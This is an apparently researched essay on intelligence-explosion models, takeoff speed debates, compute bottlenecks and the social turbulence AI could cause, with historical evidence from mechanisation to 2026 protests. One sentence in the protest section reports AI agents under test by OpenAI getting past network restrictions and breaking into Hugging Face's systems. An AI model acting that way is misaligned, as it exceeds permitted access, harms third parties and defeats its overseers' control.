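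Efficiency progress is the most important input in this model, and nobody has measured it well. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined. The four estimates that Tadepalli pools range from about 9% a year to a factor of 3.2 a year. Because returns are so close to 1, a small slowdown could have a large effect. Lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration in the model, rather than only delay it. If the true value is 2.5, the top of the 95% range, the same reduction would make little difference.

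Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff had estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, over a period in which Claude gained 16 points. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower because the staff's estimate is probably too high.

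This result is an average over the whole period, so the most recent points could be worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also say there is almost no direct evidence on how much an extra point of capability adds to research effort. Companies could help by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models.

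Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress could accelerate and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. AI might improve some algorithms much more than others, since people can verify a faster piece of code more easily than a better model design. The algorithms that had not improved would then limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. The interim period might contain several growth spurts, so anyone who extrapolated from the middle of one would expect the period to end much too soon.

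### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers still need computers to test their ideas. If they could make up for fewer experiments by designing them better, a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up research with the existing hardware. Otherwise, the supply of computing power would limit the pace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, research labour and computing power can largely replace each other. When it is below 1, adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

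*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion through software alone depends on this number, $\sigma$. The paper models the growth of algorithm quality as the product of research effort, raised to a power $\lambda$, and existing quality, raised to a power $\phi$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which earlier estimates leave open. If $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires $\phi > 1$. Whitfill and Wu find $\phi > 1$ implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

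They estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by giving each employee much more of it, computing power and labor are probably substitutes. This approach gave $\sigma = 2.58$.

Their other specification counts experiments near the size of the largest current models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so its cost rises even while chips get cheaper. This specification gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

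Neither estimate is very strong. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not have separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent one third as much on it as on training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this fraction would not matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but a large change over time could make both estimates wrong. The first estimate, which supports easy substitution, also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. One robustness check that calculates it differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below 1, though not by more than its margin of error.

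The effect of a delay also depends on $\sigma$. If computing power is a bottleneck, limits on chips would lengthen the run-up, because more AI researchers could not make up for the missing hardware. But a pause in AI research while factories kept producing chips would build up a stock of the scarce hardware, and progress could be very fast when the pause ended. If AI researchers can easily do without extra computing power, limits on chips would lengthen the run-up much less.

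Knowledge can build up in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly when companies train very large models. They give an extreme case in which capability $C$ depends on software quality $S$ and training computing power $K$ as

$$C = \min(S, K) \times K$$

Suppose that $S$ and $K$ are both 10, so $C$ is 100. If a rule caps $K$ while researchers raise $S$ to 100, capability stays at 100 and the cap appears to work. When the rule ends and $K$ doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400. It would have reached only 200 if software had not improved during the cap. Real AI development is probably much less extreme, but the example shows that progress can continue during a pause even when capability stays flat.

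### Gradual or abrupt takeoff

Before most of these estimates existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether there would be a long visible run-up. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) develops his comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction in more detail. The key number for the first reactor was $k$, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if $k$ is above 1.

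In the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile had a $k$ of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Fermi had time to watch the instruments and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The doubling took so long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them $k$ would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought $k$ to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Operators can therefore have minutes or almost no time to respond at the same $k$, depending on the slowest step the reaction needs.

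The equivalent slow steps for AI are things like building a chip factory. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can improve itself quickly without waiting for new factories. He does not offer the reactor as an argument that AI must behave this way, and he admits that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate when it would happen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a similar idea with a "recursive reproduction number". In this account, self-amplifying improvement begins when the whole research system crosses a stability boundary, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. The account has limited practical value for now because existing tests do not measure how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

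Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 for expecting a gradual takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would already be extraordinary. His main reason was that before anyone builds a system with a huge effect, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. For a given date of superintelligence, a gradual takeoff means larger effects beforehand, and it does not imply that the date is late.

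Yudkowsky did not accept that a slightly worse AI system would have only a slightly smaller effect. His main example was evolution. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours but not even a tenth of our technology. A small change in design apparently produced a much more general kind of intelligence, and he thinks AI research could find a similar change. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and so should find the intermediate gains first. Yudkowsky answered that the example shows such jumps are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late, so steady economic growth would not be evidence of safety.

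The key question is how much of the final effect a nearly finished system would have. Nobody has a good estimate of this, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was assisting human researchers. This looks like the useful intermediate stage that Christiano expected. But the effects in the wider economy have been much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This pattern could be the beginning of a gradual takeoff, but it is also roughly what Yudkowsky would expect to see before an abrupt one.

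How a delay helps depends on which view is right. If takeoff is gradual, people can see the effects grow, slow the work while it is under way and gain useful years. If takeoff is abrupt, there may be almost no final run-up to lengthen, and a delay would help mainly by adding time before takeoff begins.

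## Why the interim period might be socially turbulent

A longer interim period gives people more time to react, but it may also mean more years of upheaval. Social turbulence depends on how fast work, politics, institutions and shared beliefs change compared with how fast people can adjust, so even a very large change need not be turbulent. If AI took sixty years to take over most office work, few people would have to lose a job mid-career, because older workers would retire and younger ones would train for something else. If it took six years, most office workers would lose their work mid-career.

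### From future shock to a century in a decade

The American writer Alvin Toffler popularised the term "future shock" in a 1970 book of that name. He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller whose habits don't work abroad. Unlike a traveller, someone whose own society changes too quickly can't go back to the old one. Toffler was mainly concerned with individuals. He thought people had a limited capacity to adapt, and that too much novelty could overload their senses and judgement and even make them ill. He cited research linking the number of recent changes in a person's life, such as a marriage or a new job, to later illness. Such research compares people within one society, so it is weak evidence about what happens when everybody's circumstances change at once.

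Solomonoff asked how a scientific community a hundred times as large as the existing one would affect society. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, any one of which might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. But he did not think that introducing a technology slowly guaranteed that people would use it well. They had had many years to consider what to do with nuclear energy, and in his view they had spent enormous sums on it for little of value.

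MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a slower rate, a century of technological progress in a decade. It also drops Solomonoff's assumption that a hundred times as much research yields a hundred times as much progress. In its model, ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade.

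"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how fast change could come by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this version, three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

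The trouble comes from uneven acceleration. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, and Kennedy, thinking ten times as fast, would not notice any hurry. But human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore describe a second scenario, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At Solomonoff's hundredfold speed, people would be awake for ten minutes a day.

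Toffler worried about people's health and Solomonoff about their understanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mostly about decisions, especially ones that are hard to reverse. They argue that rapid progress brings particular difficulties because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, though they say explicitly that they are not arguing it is worse than ordinary progress.

### Five ways turbulence could arise

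The most familiar cause of turbulence is the loss of paid work. Once AI can do a job's tasks for less than a person costs, some firms use it to produce more with the same staff, while others cut staff or stop hiring beginners. People without jobs spend less, governments collect less income tax while paying more in benefits, and voters look for someone to blame. Large losses require AI that can do the work, but employers can start cutting back before then. An employer who thinks software will replace accountants in three years may stop training them now. Slower AI progress would not necessarily prevent the losses. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe *AI 2040*, a plan for a deliberate slowdown in which only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

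Slow institutions cause a different problem. Regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, and then they have to investigate it, draft a rule and enforce it. If this takes three years, the rule will govern a technology that lasts ten years for seven of them, but it will be six generations late for a technology that is replaced every six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse call today's milder version the "pacing problem" and expect a technology explosion to make it ten times worse. Only actual technological change causes this problem, because a forecast cannot make a rule obsolete. A forecast could even help if legislators believed it early enough to act.

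Rivalry, by contrast, can do damage before the technology works. A nuclear-armed state with an effective missile defence could attack without fear of retaliation. If its rival believes, even wrongly, that such a defence is two years away, the rival has a reason to strike first while its own missiles still work as a deterrent. Companies and politicians face less deadly versions of the same pressure. In another interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, said he expected competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations.

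People could also stop agreeing on what is true. AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, and it may also make real discoveries that hardly anyone can check. Fakes do not require much further progress in AI. Even in the slowest scenario in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online, which erodes trust in elections. Knowing that good fakes exist makes this worse, because people can then dismiss real recordings as fake.

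MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve society's reasoning overall, through better fact-checking, forecasting and advice. One objection is that they seriously underestimate how far shared belief could collapse. A fact-check persuades only people who already agree on what counts as evidence. A forecaster needs years to build a track record, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that long. Many people also prefer a system that flatters them to one that corrects them.

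Moorhouse has replied that people already take most of their knowledge on trust, and that false beliefs survive mainly where they have no consequences for the believer. Someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth for a lifetime, but would soon discover a mistake about which side of the road to drive on. This is a good reason to doubt a total collapse, but it is less reassuring about politics. A voter who is wrong about whether a laboratory's newest system is safe is no worse off than a voter who is right, so the beliefs that matter most in an interim period may be the least likely to be corrected.

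Finally, fear of what is coming can cause turbulence even if AI does not change. People who expect to lose their jobs save more and spend less, which puts other people out of work. Students abandon long training courses, and some people protest or turn to violence. Solomonoff pointed out that a prediction can alter what it predicts, so any of several different forecasts might come true if it were published. A widely believed forecast of mass unemployment could cause some of the unemployment it predicts, although the resulting slump would be an ordinary recession, which governments have some experience of treating.

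These differences affect what a delay could achieve. A halt in AI progress would slow job losses and keep rules from becoming obsolete as quickly. It would do much less to reduce fear and rivalry, and could prolong both if people still expected the singularity.

### Whether faster change means worse turbulence

The simplest argument for turbulence rests on four claims, all open to doubt: AI will speed up research, faster research will change everyday life faster, people and institutions cannot speed up to match, and the further they fall behind, the worse the turbulence will be.

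MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even allowing for slow experiments and shortages of equipment. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. Part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer is that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could bring the average up to a century's worth even if medicine made no progress.

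This argument supports rapid progress better than it supports turbulence. Doing a hundred years of pure mathematics in ten would leave most people's lives much the same. Turbulence depends on how quickly the fields that change jobs, weapons and the information people receive advance, and some of these fields need physical experiments or factories.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the next claim, that faster research means faster change in everyday life. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is the slowest, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations must change their habits, rules and structures. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners gained little until they had redesigned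 the building and the work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, however fast the methods improve.

Their argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, but weaker where new firms can replace old ones that are slow to adapt. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, competition from firms organised around AI pushes established businesses to accept legal risks they would otherwise avoid. Criminals can also use AI without waiting for institutional approval. Slow adoption doesn't limit fear or military rivalry either.

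Slow adoption also does not imply that society has decades. AI companies are the quickest to adopt their own systems, and their research is what brings the event horizon closer. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that most workplaces will change slowly, and the interim period could still last only a few years.

People and institutions can speed up, but only to some extent. Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology in terms people could understand and would predict the results of different policies. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that could not be explained. In an interview about *AI 2040* published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expected people to keep thinking at their usual speed while talking to assistants that thought a hundred times as fast. Society would then change faster than it ever has, but much more slowly than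 the assistants could manage. Some adjustments take a fixed time whatever advice people get. A term of office lasts four or five years, and a new electrician needs years of practice. Governments can act within days in an emergency, but usually by skipping the checks that catch mistakes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to doubt the claim that a wider gap means worse turbulence. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. A slow one takes decades or centuries, long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, and people may not notice it before the outcome is settled. A moderate one takes months or years, and this is the case in which he expects "geopolitical, social, and economic turbulence", as people and groups manoeuvre to gain from the change.

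His wording is more careful than the usual summary. He says a moderate takeoff "could" lead to turbulence, and that similar problems can arise in a slow one. He also thinks upheaval might make a well-planned response harder but permit more radical solutions than calmer times would.

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a human adult. The interim period starts earlier, so a takeoff of a few days could follow several turbulent years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow, so their "slow" includes much of what Bostrom calls moderate. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow takeoff is not clearly safer, because capable AI would bring massive economic and probably social changes long before it became superhuman. If "slow" here means years, this is roughly compatible with Bostrom's praise of slow takeoffs.

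A toy calculation shows how faster change can be both worse and less turbulent. Suppose an interim period of $T$ years raises $N$ major questions at a steady rate, such as who pays people without work or who may own an automated army. Institutions settle $b$ questions a year. If questions arrive faster than that, $N - bT$ of them remain unsettled at the end. The backlog grows steadily from zero, so its average is half its final size, and the total burden over the period, counted in question-years, is

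$$U = \frac{T(N - bT)}{2}$$

With 100 questions and institutions that settle five a year, the results are:

| Length of the interim period | Questions unsettled at the end | Burden during the period (question-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 | 47.5 |
| 5 years | 75 | 187.5 |
| 10 years | 50 | 250 |
| 15 years | 25 | 187.5 |
| 20 years | 0 | 0 |

Shorter interim periods always leave more unsettled at the end, which fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry. But the burden people live through is greatest when the period lasts ten years, as Bostrom's view would suggest. A one-year period would be comparatively quiet but probably much more dangerous, because people would reach the event horizon with almost nothing decided.

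The numbers are invented, and the steady rates are a simplification. If AI helped institutions settle ten questions a year instead of five, the peak burden would move to five years and halve to 125. Turbulence could also slow the institutions down, for instance if a parliament spent its time on riots instead of legislation. Longer periods would then look worse than they do in the table.

### How scenarios picture these years

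Governments and research groups have written detailed scenarios of the near future. The Government Office for Science built five scenarios from six uncertainties, scoring each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI well beyond that of 2026.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Considerable opposition; populist parties campaign against AI |
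| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Mixed |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Fairly high trust |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Large protests; AI is the decisive political issue |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Mass protests |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate most work that people can do remotely, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. In Slow Burn, AI is much weaker than in Augmented Growth and has displaced few workers, but there is organised opposition, so politics are more hostile.

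This suggests, but does not prove, that capability alone does not determine turbulence. The Government Office for Science chose the levels of displacement as inputs and then wrote narratives to fit them. Experts checked that the combinations were coherent, but nobody estimated how likely they were. The scenarios also leave out any policy response by the UK government, because officials are supposed to test policies against them. A real government would respond to recession-level unemployment, so the scenarios with large job losses may be bleaker than what would actually happen, at least in Britain.

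Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself quickly and whether one actor dominates. In "Plateau", AI progress levels off. In its calm ending, there is an investment crash, but most people have time to adapt. In its turbulent ending, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. Automated hacking then hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments, people trust digital news less, and crowds protest in several capitals.

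A giant training run disappoints in the calm ending and succeeds in the turbulent one, so comparing the two endings does not isolate the effect of bad luck or bad policy. "Plateau" also assumes that AI agents keep losing track of long tasks, which METR's time-horizon results had already made doubtful by 2026. Its account of how quickly attackers could use a leaked capability does not depend on that assumption and remains plausible.

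*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years. Some familiar turbulence comes early. Junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026. After that, a few people in one company and two governments make most of the important decisions, and the public learns of the most alarming evidence from a leak. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other the developers slow down and keep control, but power stays with a small group.

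In the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the public has little time to become turbulent, as one would expect from Bostrom's account of a very fast transition. This follows from the scenario's assumed speed. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research had moved to the end of 2028. An extra year or more would give the public in such a scenario more time to organise and rival governments more time to manoeuvre.

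## Evidence of turbulence, from early mechanisation to 2026

The scenarios describe turbulence that has not happened yet. Economists have measured the turbulence that earlier machines caused, and they are now looking for early signs of similar turbulence since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The historical evidence is better, partly because historians know how those episodes ended.

### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

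Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019) quotes these figures from the economic historian Robert Allen. If pay had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more than they did. Allen called the gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1844. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% while output rose by 90%.

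There is no unmechanised Britain to compare with the real one, so *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses a model to simulate the whole economy. In the model, new technology raises demand for machinery and buildings, which increases their owners' profits. The owners save and invest part of these profits. Wages start to keep pace with output only when enough capital has built up for the new technology, which in Britain took until about the middle of the nineteenth century. In the simulations, technical progress was the main cause of the industrial revolution, and growing inequality was part of the same process.

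A simulation like this shows the effect of machines only if its model is right, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between places with and without machines. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers do not buy the same goods that they make. If cloth gets cheaper while bread and rent do not, a weaver whose wage is worth as much cloth as before can still struggle to feed a family. On Crafts's reading, owners did not gain at the workers' expense, and Allen's explanation is largely unnecessary.

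What families could afford probably affected social turbulence more than labour's share of national income did. Engels' pause is good evidence that living standards can lag behind output for two generations, but much weaker evidence that machines caused the lag. Wage data alone also cannot show whether people rebelled.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm workers used to thresh grain by hand, separating it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, many of them in the name of a fictitious "Captain Swing". They included arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Army units ended the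 unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. They then matched the results to the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

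This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide some of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil, which should affect unrest only through its effect on where farmers bought machines. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, which was hard to grow on heavy clay in Britain. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. The two groups did not differ much in poor relief, population density or earlier unrest, and soil made no significant difference to rioting in the decades before 1830.

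In this analysis, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more incidents per parish. The simple comparison, with controls, gives less than 0.4. The estimates differ partly because the advertisements missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. The direction of the effect is therefore much more credible than its size.

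Another explanation is possible if wheat parishes differed in some other way that mattered only in 1830. The harvest that year was poor, and a wheat failure would have hurt the same light-soil parishes that had the machines. Caprettini and Voth control for how well each parish suited cereals in general, but that would not fully rule out a problem specific to wheat.

Machines were also only one of several causes. The sources record a machine in only about 5% of parishes, and the riot rates above imply that about nine in ten rioting parishes had no recorded machine. Many of these parishes probably had one that no newspaper mentioned. But labourers had other grievances. Landowners had enclosed common land where poor families used to keep animals, and poor relief was under strain. News had also arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and parishes near the first riot were more likely to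 have riots.

The effect of the machines depended on what other options workers had. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was about one third as strong as in the more distant half, presumably because workers could leave for the towns. The link was stronger where more land had been enclosed. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

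A 2017 version of the paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. If so, turbulence can delay technology. This finding deserves less confidence than the paper's other findings because the published article leaves it out of its abstract and conclusions.

### Robots and the 2016 election

In a democracy, people who lose out to machines can protest by voting instead of destroying property. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared local labour markets in the United States and found significantly more support for Donald Trump in 2016 where industry had adopted more robots. To separate the effect of robots from other economic shocks, they also tested explanations such as offshoring and import competition. They estimated that if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before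 the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency.

A small change in votes would have been enough to change the result in each of those states, because Trump won them all by less than one percentage point. The calculation holds everything else constant. A car maker that could not buy robots might have moved the work to Mexico, with a similar effect on its workers' votes.

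The main rival explanation is that the places with the most robots, many of them car-making towns in the Midwest, may have moved towards Trump because of immigration, his message on trade, or the loss of young people over decades. Controls for trade and offshoring address part of this, but no list of controls can cover every difference between Detroit and Denver. The Swing study answers this objection better, because it is hard to see how clay soil could affect people's politics directly. The election study still shows a plausible modern outcome, in which lost factory work changes who governs without causing a riot.

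### Young workers since 2022

The largest body of evidence on AI and jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models such as ChatGPT.

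Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so there was no general job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall was roughly 1% of jobs in the sample. It arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

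Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position then fell about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak, but the first 13 or so only returned it to its 2018–2019 level. The gap between the most and least exposed groups also halves, from 18 points to 9, when the analysis adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That adjustment may remove the effect of another cause, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

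A more awkward problem is that the pattern is much weaker in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The same pattern may reach the rest of the economy later, or it may be particular to firms like these.

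Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is the more likely cause. Juniors learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers find them harder to supervise from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Studies of AI could easily miss this, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that language models can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both, and electricians are near the bottom.

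They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Relative to hiring of construction carpenters, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts has switched from a junior to a senior.

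Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They found the same pattern among bank tellers and receptionists, who cannot usually work from home. The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and identify junior workers by position and work history, while the payroll study uses age. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and AI agents improved a great deal after that. They say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

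The timing makes it hard to argue that AI started the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. As late as September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. AI cannot have affected hiring much when so few firms used it, unless employers were already acting on what they expected it to do.

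Unemployment figures do not show an AI shock either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% were in jobs that do not usually need a degree. These figures are poor, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Some of the trouble therefore seems to affect young workers in general.

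AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall by mid-2026. The shortfall has kept widening long after the pandemic and the rise in interest rates, and it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. It is much less clear that AI started it. The 19% figure from the payroll study is not an estimate of how many young people AI has put out of work.

### Marches, strikes and sign-ups

Protests against AI combine worries about work with fear of what comes later. The February 2026 march in London brought together PauseAI, which wants companies to stop developing more advanced models, and Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called it the biggest AI protest yet in the UK. PauseAI had started much smaller, as ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development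 on hold* (2024) shows. In November, marchers in London again demanded a pause and tighter regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

In San Francisco, a group called Stop the AI Race demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if every other major company credibly does the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) found that people on the group's July march also complained about rents, job cuts and the environment. Many technology companies in the city had recently announced mass layoffs (rf-news, *San Francisco*). The group rallied again in September outside a software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

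| Date | City | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Financial Express |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | 350 to 400 | rf-news, Financial Express |
| September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
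| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

The London marches grew about fifteenfold in less than two years, but from almost nothing. The counts are too rough to show whether the marches grew further between February and November. In July, between those two marches, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September rally in San Francisco took place on a Thursday morning, so its low turnout doesn't show that the movement was shrinking. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports a nationwide American protest in October for a freeze on AI development, which included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters.

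These numbers are tiny for a political movement. Police estimated that about 750,000 people marched in London against the Iraq war in February 2003, some 2,500 times the peak turnout of February 2026. Workers have mobilised in larger numbers when AI threatened their own jobs. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and their settlement limited how studios could use AI, though the dispute was also about pay and staffing.

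A minority of campaigners have done more than march. Earlier protests at OpenAI's headquarters had led to arrests and criminal charges, but the July march passed without confrontation with the police, who closed streets for it. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, interrupts conferences and industry dinners. By late 2026 campaigners had also held hunger strikes. However, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

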